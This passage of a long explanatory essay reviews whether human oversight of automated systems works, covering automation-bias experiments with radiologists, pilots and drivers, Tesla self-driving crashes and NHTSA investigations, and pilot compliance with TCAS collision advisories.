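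Whether patients are worse off depends on what the hospital would have done otherwise. If its doctors would get 10% of these cases wrong without the program, the program is still an improvement. Green's argument is strongest where the alternative was better software or a competent human working without software.

Green concludes that better-designed oversight, such as making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, has limits. He also does not think that agencies should simply remove the human. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Medicine already has part of this process, since the FDA requires many AI products to meet standards of safety and effectiveness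 before sale, but Green would also require evidence about the people who check the algorithm.

### The thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), illustrates the argument with one patient. An endocrinologist examines the patient's thyroid, a gland in the neck, with ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious. The endocrinologist has the final say on whether to order a biopsy.

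| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the flag** | The patient has a needless biopsy, and perhaps further treatment | The patient gets a prompt diagnosis |
| **Override it** | The patient avoids the biopsy, but the clinician must document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient | The diagnosis comes late, the patient may suffer for it, and the clinician may be liable |

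The clinician would usually be right to doubt such a flag. According to Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2023), about 95% of thyroid nodules are benign, and many of the cancers would never cause symptoms or death. Suppose the tool flags 90% of cancers and 20% of benign nodules. Among 1,000 nodules, it would flag 45 of the 50 cancers and 190 of the 950 benign ones, so about one flag in five would be correct. The clinician's impression that this nodule is a cyst further lowers the odds that the flag is correct.

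But if she overrides the flag, she has to fill in paperwork and explain herself even when she is right, and occasionally she faces a lawsuit when she is wrong. If she accepts it, any harm falls mostly on the patient, though accepting isn't entirely safe for her either. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a warning from Medical Protection, which supports British doctors facing claims, that doctors could also become the obvious target after following bad advice.

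A needle biopsy is a fairly minor procedure, so accepting the flag may be good medicine even at these odds. But the clinician may accept it to save herself time and legal risk, in which case the patient gains little from her having the final say. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They object that clinicians, who are already short of time, must then guarantee the safety of software they can't inspect while also looking after patients. In their view, the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and patients can't rely on it as a failsafe.

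### Errors that one reviewer cannot see

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to "cursory approvals". They add that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have enormous patient loads, it is unrealistic to rely on someone always being available to check, and doing so may even add to the risk.

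Giving reviewers more time would not help them spot harms that show up only across many patients, because they see one patient at a time. Suppose software misses 10% of cancers in most patients but 20% in one ethnic group. A radiologist who sees ten cancers a year in that group should expect the software to miss two of them instead of one. She could not tell that difference from bad luck, even if she eventually learned of every miss.

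The legal scholar Nicholson Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, draws a similar conclusion from how American regulation works. Federal agencies test some products centrally, and hospitals are supposed to test them locally, but many small hospitals lack the staff. Any problems that both layers miss reach the clinician. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, one of his examples is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at a single X-ray would have had no reason to suspect this. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data, so clinicians often could not have checked whether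 a product suited their patients.

The same problem arises in a simpler form with clinical notes. Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record can leave something out, and the draft may not show that anything is missing. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns against confusing a clinician's formal responsibility for such a note with effective control of the risk.

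Price also points out that the expert is often absent. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, he gives the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to double-check it, so it is useless where there isn't one. The FDA avoided this problem in diabetic eye screening by authorising software to report the result itself.

### Four conditions for a real final say

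Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen have turned this kind of criticism into a set of requirements. Their commentary in npj Digital Medicine, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises, argues that human judgement protects patients only if the reviewer has:

- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
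- the practical ability to intervene

A law or hospital policy that gives someone the final say gives them authority, but not the knowledge, time or practical means to use it. Both crews in the 737 MAX crashes had the authority, but the first lacked knowledge of the automated system and the second had no practical way to intervene. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists five abilities for overseers, and having enough time to act is not one of them.

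*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, adds that the clinician must be able to keep working safely when the system is unavailable. That seems right, since a doctor who can't work without the software is in a poor position to reject its advice.

The conditions are useful because different jobs fail different ones:

| Condition | Radiologist with a full worklist | Driver supervising driver assistance |
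|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can read the scan, but often can't see how the software reached its result | Can see the road, but often can't tell whether the software has detected a hazard |
| Time | Minutes, with more scans waiting | Seconds or less |
| Authority | Full, but rejecting a finding may require a written explanation | Full, and the car never asks for a reason |
| Ability to intervene | Good until the report goes out | Good if the driver is watching and ready to steer or brake |

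Suppose the radiologist has 80 scans to read in an eight-hour shift, which gives her six minutes for each. If checking the software's result properly adds two minutes per scan, she can finish only 60, leaving 20 patients without a report. She will probably shorten the checks instead, because her manager can see an unread scan but not a hurried check. Her hospital could fix this by hiring another radiologist or by limiting the results she has to check.

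Extra staff can't help a driver supervising software that brakes for her. At 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h), a car braking hard needs roughly 65 metres to stop. A driver who takes one second to react covers another 30, so she must decide to brake at least 95 metres from a stationary queue. If the software normally starts braking at 100 metres, she has about a sixth of a second to conclude that it won't. She could brake earlier herself, but then the software would be of little benefit. If it normally started braking at 200 metres, she would have three and a half seconds. The driver's real authority therefore depends partly on how the software drives when it is working well.

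A reviewer can also notice an error and still fail to stop it. In 2025 a healthy man in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening after an AI tool called Annie summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable angina and invented a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. According to *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, in the newsletter rationals, the health service said a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft, but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. Officials called it "a one-off case of human error", but the procedure was also weak, because it allowed a draft that someone had already found to be wrong into the patient's record.

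### Repairing the check or removing it

The critics propose quite different remedies. Abulibdeh and colleagues would treat AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software. Price would keep clinicians in the loop for now but give them narrower jobs, with training and support. He says a hospital should specify whether it expects a clinician to verify a result or to explain it kindly to a patient, because these are different jobs. In the long run, he wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight from clinicians, so that it can be used where experts are scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of its decisions.

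Price's long-term plan is close to the case for machine authority, but the evidence that people review badly doesn't establish that case. A doctor who approves everything neither catches errors nor introduces any, so removing her would save time without changing the error rate. If she catches even one error in ten and seldom overrides a correct result, removing her would make care less accurate.

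The JAMA essay on autonomous AI, by contrast, predicts that humans who stay in the loop to correct AI's errors are "likely to worsen" care (quoted in Physicians Practice, 2026). For that to happen, doctors would have to override the AI wrongly and often, which a doctor who approves nearly everything can't be doing. Cursory approval and harmful overrides may both be common in medicine, but they call for different remedies, so a hospital needs to know which problem it has.

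Removing the reviewer would also leave Price's audits to find the errors. But Price reports in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI's mistakes often go unnoticed, and that a health system that does notice one has no obvious way to tell others. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares a human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. Patients would need persuading too. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI.

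Defenders of human authority can reply that hospitals and manufacturers should make that authority real, with enough staff, clearer displays and regular monitoring. Sometimes it already is, as in the Swedish mammography trial, where radiologists often declined to recall women in the software's highest-risk group.

That trial is probably the best evidence that a redesigned workflow can leave people able to overrule the software in practice. But it did not vary the radiologists' time or display separately, or measure how many of the software's errors they caught.

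Colonoscopy offers some indirect support. The software marks possible growths on the live video, and the doctor can check each one quickly by looking closer, without knowing how the software works. According to Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, a review of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants found that these systems raised the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, by about 20% and cut the rate of missed adenomas by about 55%. The trials compared doctors with and without the software, so they show that it helps but don't measure how well doctors correct its mistakes.

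There is therefore little direct evidence that the repairs work. The MPS Foundation, a British research funder, said in a 2025 white paper that studies had concentrated on patient safety and left a critical gap in knowledge about how AI affects clinicians. The four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues propose are plausible, but their commentary did not test whether reviewers who meet all four catch more errors.

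Hospitals could collect much of the missing evidence themselves. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes first running a tool without showing its outputs to staff, then comparing those outputs with what happened to the patients to measure the tool's error rate. Once the tool is in use, the hospital can record which results people accept, edit or override, and compare those decisions with later outcomes. Airport security tests its screeners directly, by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A hospital could do the same with deliberately wrong AI results, provided it withdrew each one before it affected a patient's care.

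## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

An error that nobody notices usually leaves no record, so hospitals and carmakers rarely know how many of their machines' mistakes get past the people checking them. Researchers therefore plant errors in a simulator or a set of scans and count how many the participants catch. In most of these experiments, participants miss a good share of the errors, including some they could easily have seen.

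### The first experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constantly high or constantly low for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

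After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability detected roughly a third of its failures, while those using one with varying reliability detected about four-fifths. People seem to relax when a machine behaves predictably, even if it doesn't perform well.

When watching for malfunctions was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the automated routine was. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they had other tasks, as pilots, drivers and doctors usually do. Failures were far more frequent in the experiment than in a real cockpit, so its detection rates don't apply directly there.

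In the other founding experiment, published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick distinguished two ways people miss a machine's errors. People make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their simulated aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and the map were always right. In 100 events, the aid gave no prompt at six and a wrong instruction at another six.

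Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Believing that a machine makes mistakes is apparently not enough to make people look for them. The aided students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it alerted them to about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

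Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, their advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five, though they might have checked more.

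### Why practice and warnings are not enough

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research that followed and argued that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to a task the machine seems to be handling. This usually works well because it frees attention for the other tasks, and the habit grows stronger the longer nothing goes wrong. The drawback appears only when the machine fails, and even then the person may not notice the failure.

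On this account, complacency is a sensible way of working that rarely goes wrong, not just laziness. That makes it hard to train away, because more practice with a good system mostly gives people more evidence that they needn't check it. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

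Some people who follow a machine's wrong advice never look at the other evidence. Others look at it but give it too little weight, and a few look at it without taking it in. A clearer display of the raw data should help the first group more than the other two.

Even professional pilots can miss a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, where the events included a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Shutting down an engine that may be on fire is a defensible precaution. It is more worrying that many of the pilots later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

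Skitka's NASA project also tested two-person crews. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, reports that pairs made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, so Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training is slightly too strong. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives a forewarned person something to check, while a missing alert does not. The EU's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias may therefore help with false alarms, but it probably does little to help them notice a tumour that the software never marked.

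### Radiologists given wrong answers

In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on the BI-RADS scale, a standard scale on which higher numbers generally mean more suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that an AI system had supposedly suggested, but there was no such system, and the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to let the radiologists get used to them. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

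| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced gave the correct category less than half the time. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to a needless biopsy.

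The experiment's main limitation is that the system was simulated and was wrong unusually often, in 12 of 50 cases. It is unclear which way this distorts the result. Frequent errors should have made the radiologists more wary, so they might miss an even larger share of a better system's errors. But a real system's mistakes might be easier to recognise than ones the researchers picked. Some of the wrong answers may also have mattered little, since trained readers often disagree about neighbouring categories.

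*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nine radiologists using commercial software to detect cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each radiologist judged the same 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without, so the researchers could see what the same person would have decided alone. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

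| Readers (three in each group) | False findings rated "certainly not present", without and with software | Real aneurysms found, without and with software | MRI follow-ups recommended for false findings, without and with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year or so in neuroradiology | 63% → 23% | 69% → 100% | 9 → 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60% → 47% | 97% → 97% | 7 → 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% → 63% | 94% → 97% | 8 → 6 |

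The least experienced readers gained the most from the software and were also misled the most. They found every aneurysm but recommended an MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings they judged, up from nine. The changes in the other two groups were small enough to be due to chance.

Each group had three readers, so one unusually sceptical neuroradiologist could account for much of the contrast. The researchers had also encouraged trust by first demonstrating five correct results, and they told readers to look at the software's marks before the scan. The study mostly tested false alarms. Many readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook, which is the attitude most likely to leave a missed aneurysm unnoticed.

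Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding they doubted, because of the same legal risk the endocrinologist faced in the thyroid example. Closer attention would not prevent such errors.

All three groups worked faster with the software, taking an average of 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Saving time is one of the main reasons to buy such a product. But the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality points out that clinicians may check AI output less carefully to save that time.

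### Students, residents and language models

Radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also help interpret them, were less easily misled. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. The AI software had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. Participants gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the software, and then its diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

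When the software was right, accuracy rose by 13 points among the students and 15 among the professionals. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% among the students and from 68.6% to 64.3% among the professionals. These falls are far smaller than those in the mammography experiment, possibly because participants had already committed to an answer. They may also have noticed that the software was poor, since their average trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study.

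The conditions were very different from those in a hospital, though. Each person saw only three examinations, and more than four in ten took part on a mobile phone. Before any feedback, they correctly classified examinations as normal or abnormal about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

Training made a much bigger difference in a study of language-model advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. ChatGPT generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or deliberately wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

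Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was wrong. The accuracy of residents in their fourth and fifth years barely changed, from 90.7% with a reasonable estimate to 89.3% with a wrong one.

Senior residents resisted wrong advice much better than the veteran radiologists in the mammography experiment, but the tasks were very different. The written cases described what the images showed, so the residents had to know what to do about a finding but did not have to spot it. Those who knew what to do could also see that the estimate was absurd. On a scale of 1 to 5, senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1, while junior residents' was 3. Experience probably protects people more when they have a firm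 answer of their own than when the image is ambiguous and the machine's answer is plausible.

AI training seems to protect against missing the machine's errors less well than clinical training does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the recommendations. That group's average diagnostic score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the physicians whose recommendations contained no planted errors.

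The training clearly did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap could reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, finds that readers do worse when AI makes a wrong suggestion or misses a cancer, but that the studies are too few and too limited to establish how large or lasting the harm is.

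### Supervising a car that drives itself

Driver assistance closely matches the conditions that produced complacency in a 1993 study. The system works well for long stretches, and the driver has other things to attend to, such as a phone.

Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, recorded 20 volunteers driving for a month. Half had a car that could keep its speed and distance, and half had one that could also steer to stay in its lane. Drivers with the steering system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Once they were used to it, they were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The group had only about ten drivers, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the direction is what the attention account predicts. Professional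 supervisors can lapse too, as in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona.

Even a driver who is watching may wait for a warning that doesn't come. This possibility is central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a driver assistance system despite its name. The system monitors the road only through cameras. Its software has to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired their view, and then warn the driver.

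The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's "self-driving" feature in October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means the regulator has found enough to suggest a significant safety problem, although it may still find no defect.

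NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage of its investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In some, it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

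In July, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. If so, they made errors of omission like those of Skitka's students, taking the lack of an alert to mean that all was well. The missing alerts can't be the whole explanation, though, because drivers can also see fog and glare through the windscreen. Nine crashes also can't show how often drivers miss errors, because nobody has counted the drives on which the system was impaired in the same way but the driver took over in time.

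Some drivers are not watching at all. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, where police were investigating an earlier fatal crash. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, flares and cones closed off four lanes. The Tesla hit a California Highway Patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on.

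The main evidence that the system was on is the driver's statement, which investigators have not independently verified, according to Digital Trends. The car's data logs could show whether it was on. The highway patrol has not released the car's model or software version, and Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?* notes that the patrol did not say whether the system was engaged throughout. Nobody has established why the car failed to stop.

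If the logs show that the system was off, this was an ordinary case of a driver falling asleep. If they show that it was on, the software drove into a marked closure, and the driver monitoring neither kept the driver awake nor stopped the car. In either case, the driver had final authority but could not use it while asleep.

In a similar crash in June 2024, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fullerton, California, moments after an officer standing outside it jumped clear. No police were injured. The driver admitted using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). Here too, the police did not confirm which of Tesla's systems, if any, was active.

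There are other reports of inattentive drivers. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government to act on the misuse of Tesla's systems. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, reports that Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026. The videos suggest that the Fairfield driver's account is plausible, but they can't show how common the behaviour is, since people don't film the drivers who are awake.

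### Which countermeasures work

One popular idea is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents judged mammograms of 223 breasts unaided. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, along with their earlier answers and an AI system's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings. Of the breasts that experts rated suspicious, the residents rated 72.0% suspicious the first time and 82.3% the second.

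The residents still changed their minds after committing to an answer, mostly for the better. But a second look might have improved their answers even without AI, and the study had no group to test this. The AI's advice also contained no planted errors, so the study does not show that deciding first helps people reject bad advice.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of deciding first more directly with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first seems to make people more independent of the AI without making them better at telling when it is wrong. They should therefore miss fewer machine errors but wrongly override the machine more often, and a hospital can use the veto rule to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

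Explanations have helped less than their supporters hoped. In the radiography study, the heatmap alone did not help people catch the software's mistakes. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after they saw the heatmap. On X-rays with a real abnormality, the heatmap significantly reduced accuracy, which recovered only when participants saw the diagnosis.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found much the same in a larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. A deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model's output came with a heatmap, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps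 often highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but few clinicians seem to have taken this as a clue that the model was wrong.

Confidence displays have a better record, at least in aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 flight instructors in a simulator with an aid that advised them on aircraft icing (*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*). Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half could see the aid's confidence level from moment to moment, and they stalled less often.

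Displaying the machine's confidence can help people notice its errors only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. In the radiography study, the software gave one incorrect diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. A radiographer who trusted that number would have had more reason to accept the error than one who saw no number. Hospitals should therefore check how well a product's confidence scores match its accuracy on their own patients before they display those scores.

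Planted errors counter complacency more directly because they give people a reason to keep checking. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. In the 1993 experiment, people also stayed more alert when the routine's reliability kept changing. However, both were short laboratory studies, and a radiologist who sees a planted error once a month may react differently from a student who saw one an hour ago. Planted errors that come too often would also waste time and teach people to distrust a good system.

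In cars, the usual countermeasure is to monitor the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Most responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Warnings escalated if the driver didn't respond, but this became much rarer after the first week. The drivers had learned to satisfy the monitor, but they were not necessarily watching the road, and some were more likely to turn to other activities just after a warning.

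Those cars measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a camera that monitors the driver's face and eyes, which is harder to fool by nudging the wheel. But Digital Trends reports, citing Tesla's manual, that this monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when a hat or sunglasses hide the eyes. In December 2023, Tesla had recalled about two million vehicles to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and checks. Four months later, after crashes in vehicles that had received the fix, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

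A driver can look at a hazard and still not act, so better cameras could close only some of these gaps. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself almost faultlessly around a test track for 30 minutes. The researchers explained the car's limitations, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it, or perhaps trusted the researchers not to let them crash.

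## When people override the machine, are they right?

The drivers on that test track crashed because they didn't step in when they should have. People also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that was right. Many systems log how often people override them, but few organisations try to find out how often those overrides are right. That requires working out what would have happened if the person had gone along with the machine.

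### Nine million flight hours over Europe

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined whether pilots follow resolution advisories as the rules require. It used 12 months of radar recordings from the crowded airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground, so the two Eurocontrol analysts could compare the instruction to the crew with how the aircraft then climbed or descended.

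Advisories are rare. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021), an earlier summary of the study, reports about one per 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every eight years.

The analysts examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could grade the response to most of them. Eight seconds after the advisory, 38% of the aircraft were climbing or descending as required, and 34% were moving in the opposite direction. Most of the others had responded too weakly. Of these advisories, 1,004 lasted at least 12 seconds. By then, pilots were following 55% of those that could be graded, and the share of aircraft moving in the opposite direction had fallen to 17%.

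Much of the 34% figure comes from how the method counts responses, rather than from pilots steering towards the other aircraft. About two-thirds of the advisories told pilots to level off, usually because they were climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude next to another aircraft's. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the advisory appears, and has slowed to 1,000 after eight seconds. The pilot is doing what the system asked, but the method records an opposite response because the aircraft is still climbing.

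The eight-second deadline is also demanding. ICAO expects a pilot to react within five seconds and then to change the aircraft's vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, an aircraft in level flight takes another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who meets ICAO's standard but takes the full five seconds to react would therefore reach the required descent rate after 8.1 seconds, just past the deadline.

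Michalski and Drozdowski later added a second method, which allows for reaction time and gives credit to a pilot who is changing speed in the right direction at the expected pace:

| Response | First method, 8 seconds | First method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | 9% | 6% |
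| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

They think the first method may over-count opposite responses, but say they would need data recorded on board the aircraft to tell which method is better. By either method, just over half of the advisories had a correct response after 12 seconds. Compliance was worst for advisories to climb or descend, which pilots followed correctly at most about a third of the time. By the second method, pilots had not responded to nearly a quarter of these after eight seconds.

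It is much harder to say how much this reduced safety. When pilots followed an advisory to climb in a close encounter, their aircraft passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 297 feet when pilots did not respond. But the first average comes from two encounters and the second from 17. In one encounter the vertical gap was only 24 feet, although the aircraft may have been up to a nautical mile apart horizontally.

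Michalski and Drozdowski accept that their study is not well suited to determining whether safety suffers when pilots don't comply, because they would also need to estimate how far apart the aircraft would have passed without any advisory. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, give an estimate that the system cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and add that better compliance would cut it further.

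### What pilots say they did

An earlier estimate was much lower. Eurocontrol's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 90 countries. Those who had received advisories in the previous five years recalled at least 2,048 and said they had not followed at least 229 of them, or about 11%.

The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The radar study compared an aircraft's vertical speed with a target at a fixed time, whereas the survey relied on what pilots remembered and chose to report. A pilot who reacted two seconds late, or climbed at 1,000 feet per minute instead of 1,500, would probably remember having complied. The survey also covered volunteers from around the world, while the radar study covered everyone flying in one busy region. Earlier estimates had also varied with definitions, from 1% in a keyword search of a database to 35% in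 data that counted an inappropriate vertical speed as noncompliance.

The survey and the second radar method produced similar rates for the most dangerous response, manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advisory. Among pilots who described an advisory they had not followed, about 6% said they had done this. That is less than 1% of all the advisories in the survey, close to the 1% that the second method found.

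Pilots in the survey also gave their reasons, which provide some evidence on whether the overrides were right. The most common, given by 45%, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft and chose to avoid it by eye. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were too close to the ground. Only six of the 131 pilots who gave a reason said they had not trusted the system. Eurocontrol concluded that pilots might have had a legitimate reason, such as nearby terrain, in about 38% of the cases where they did not follow an advisory.

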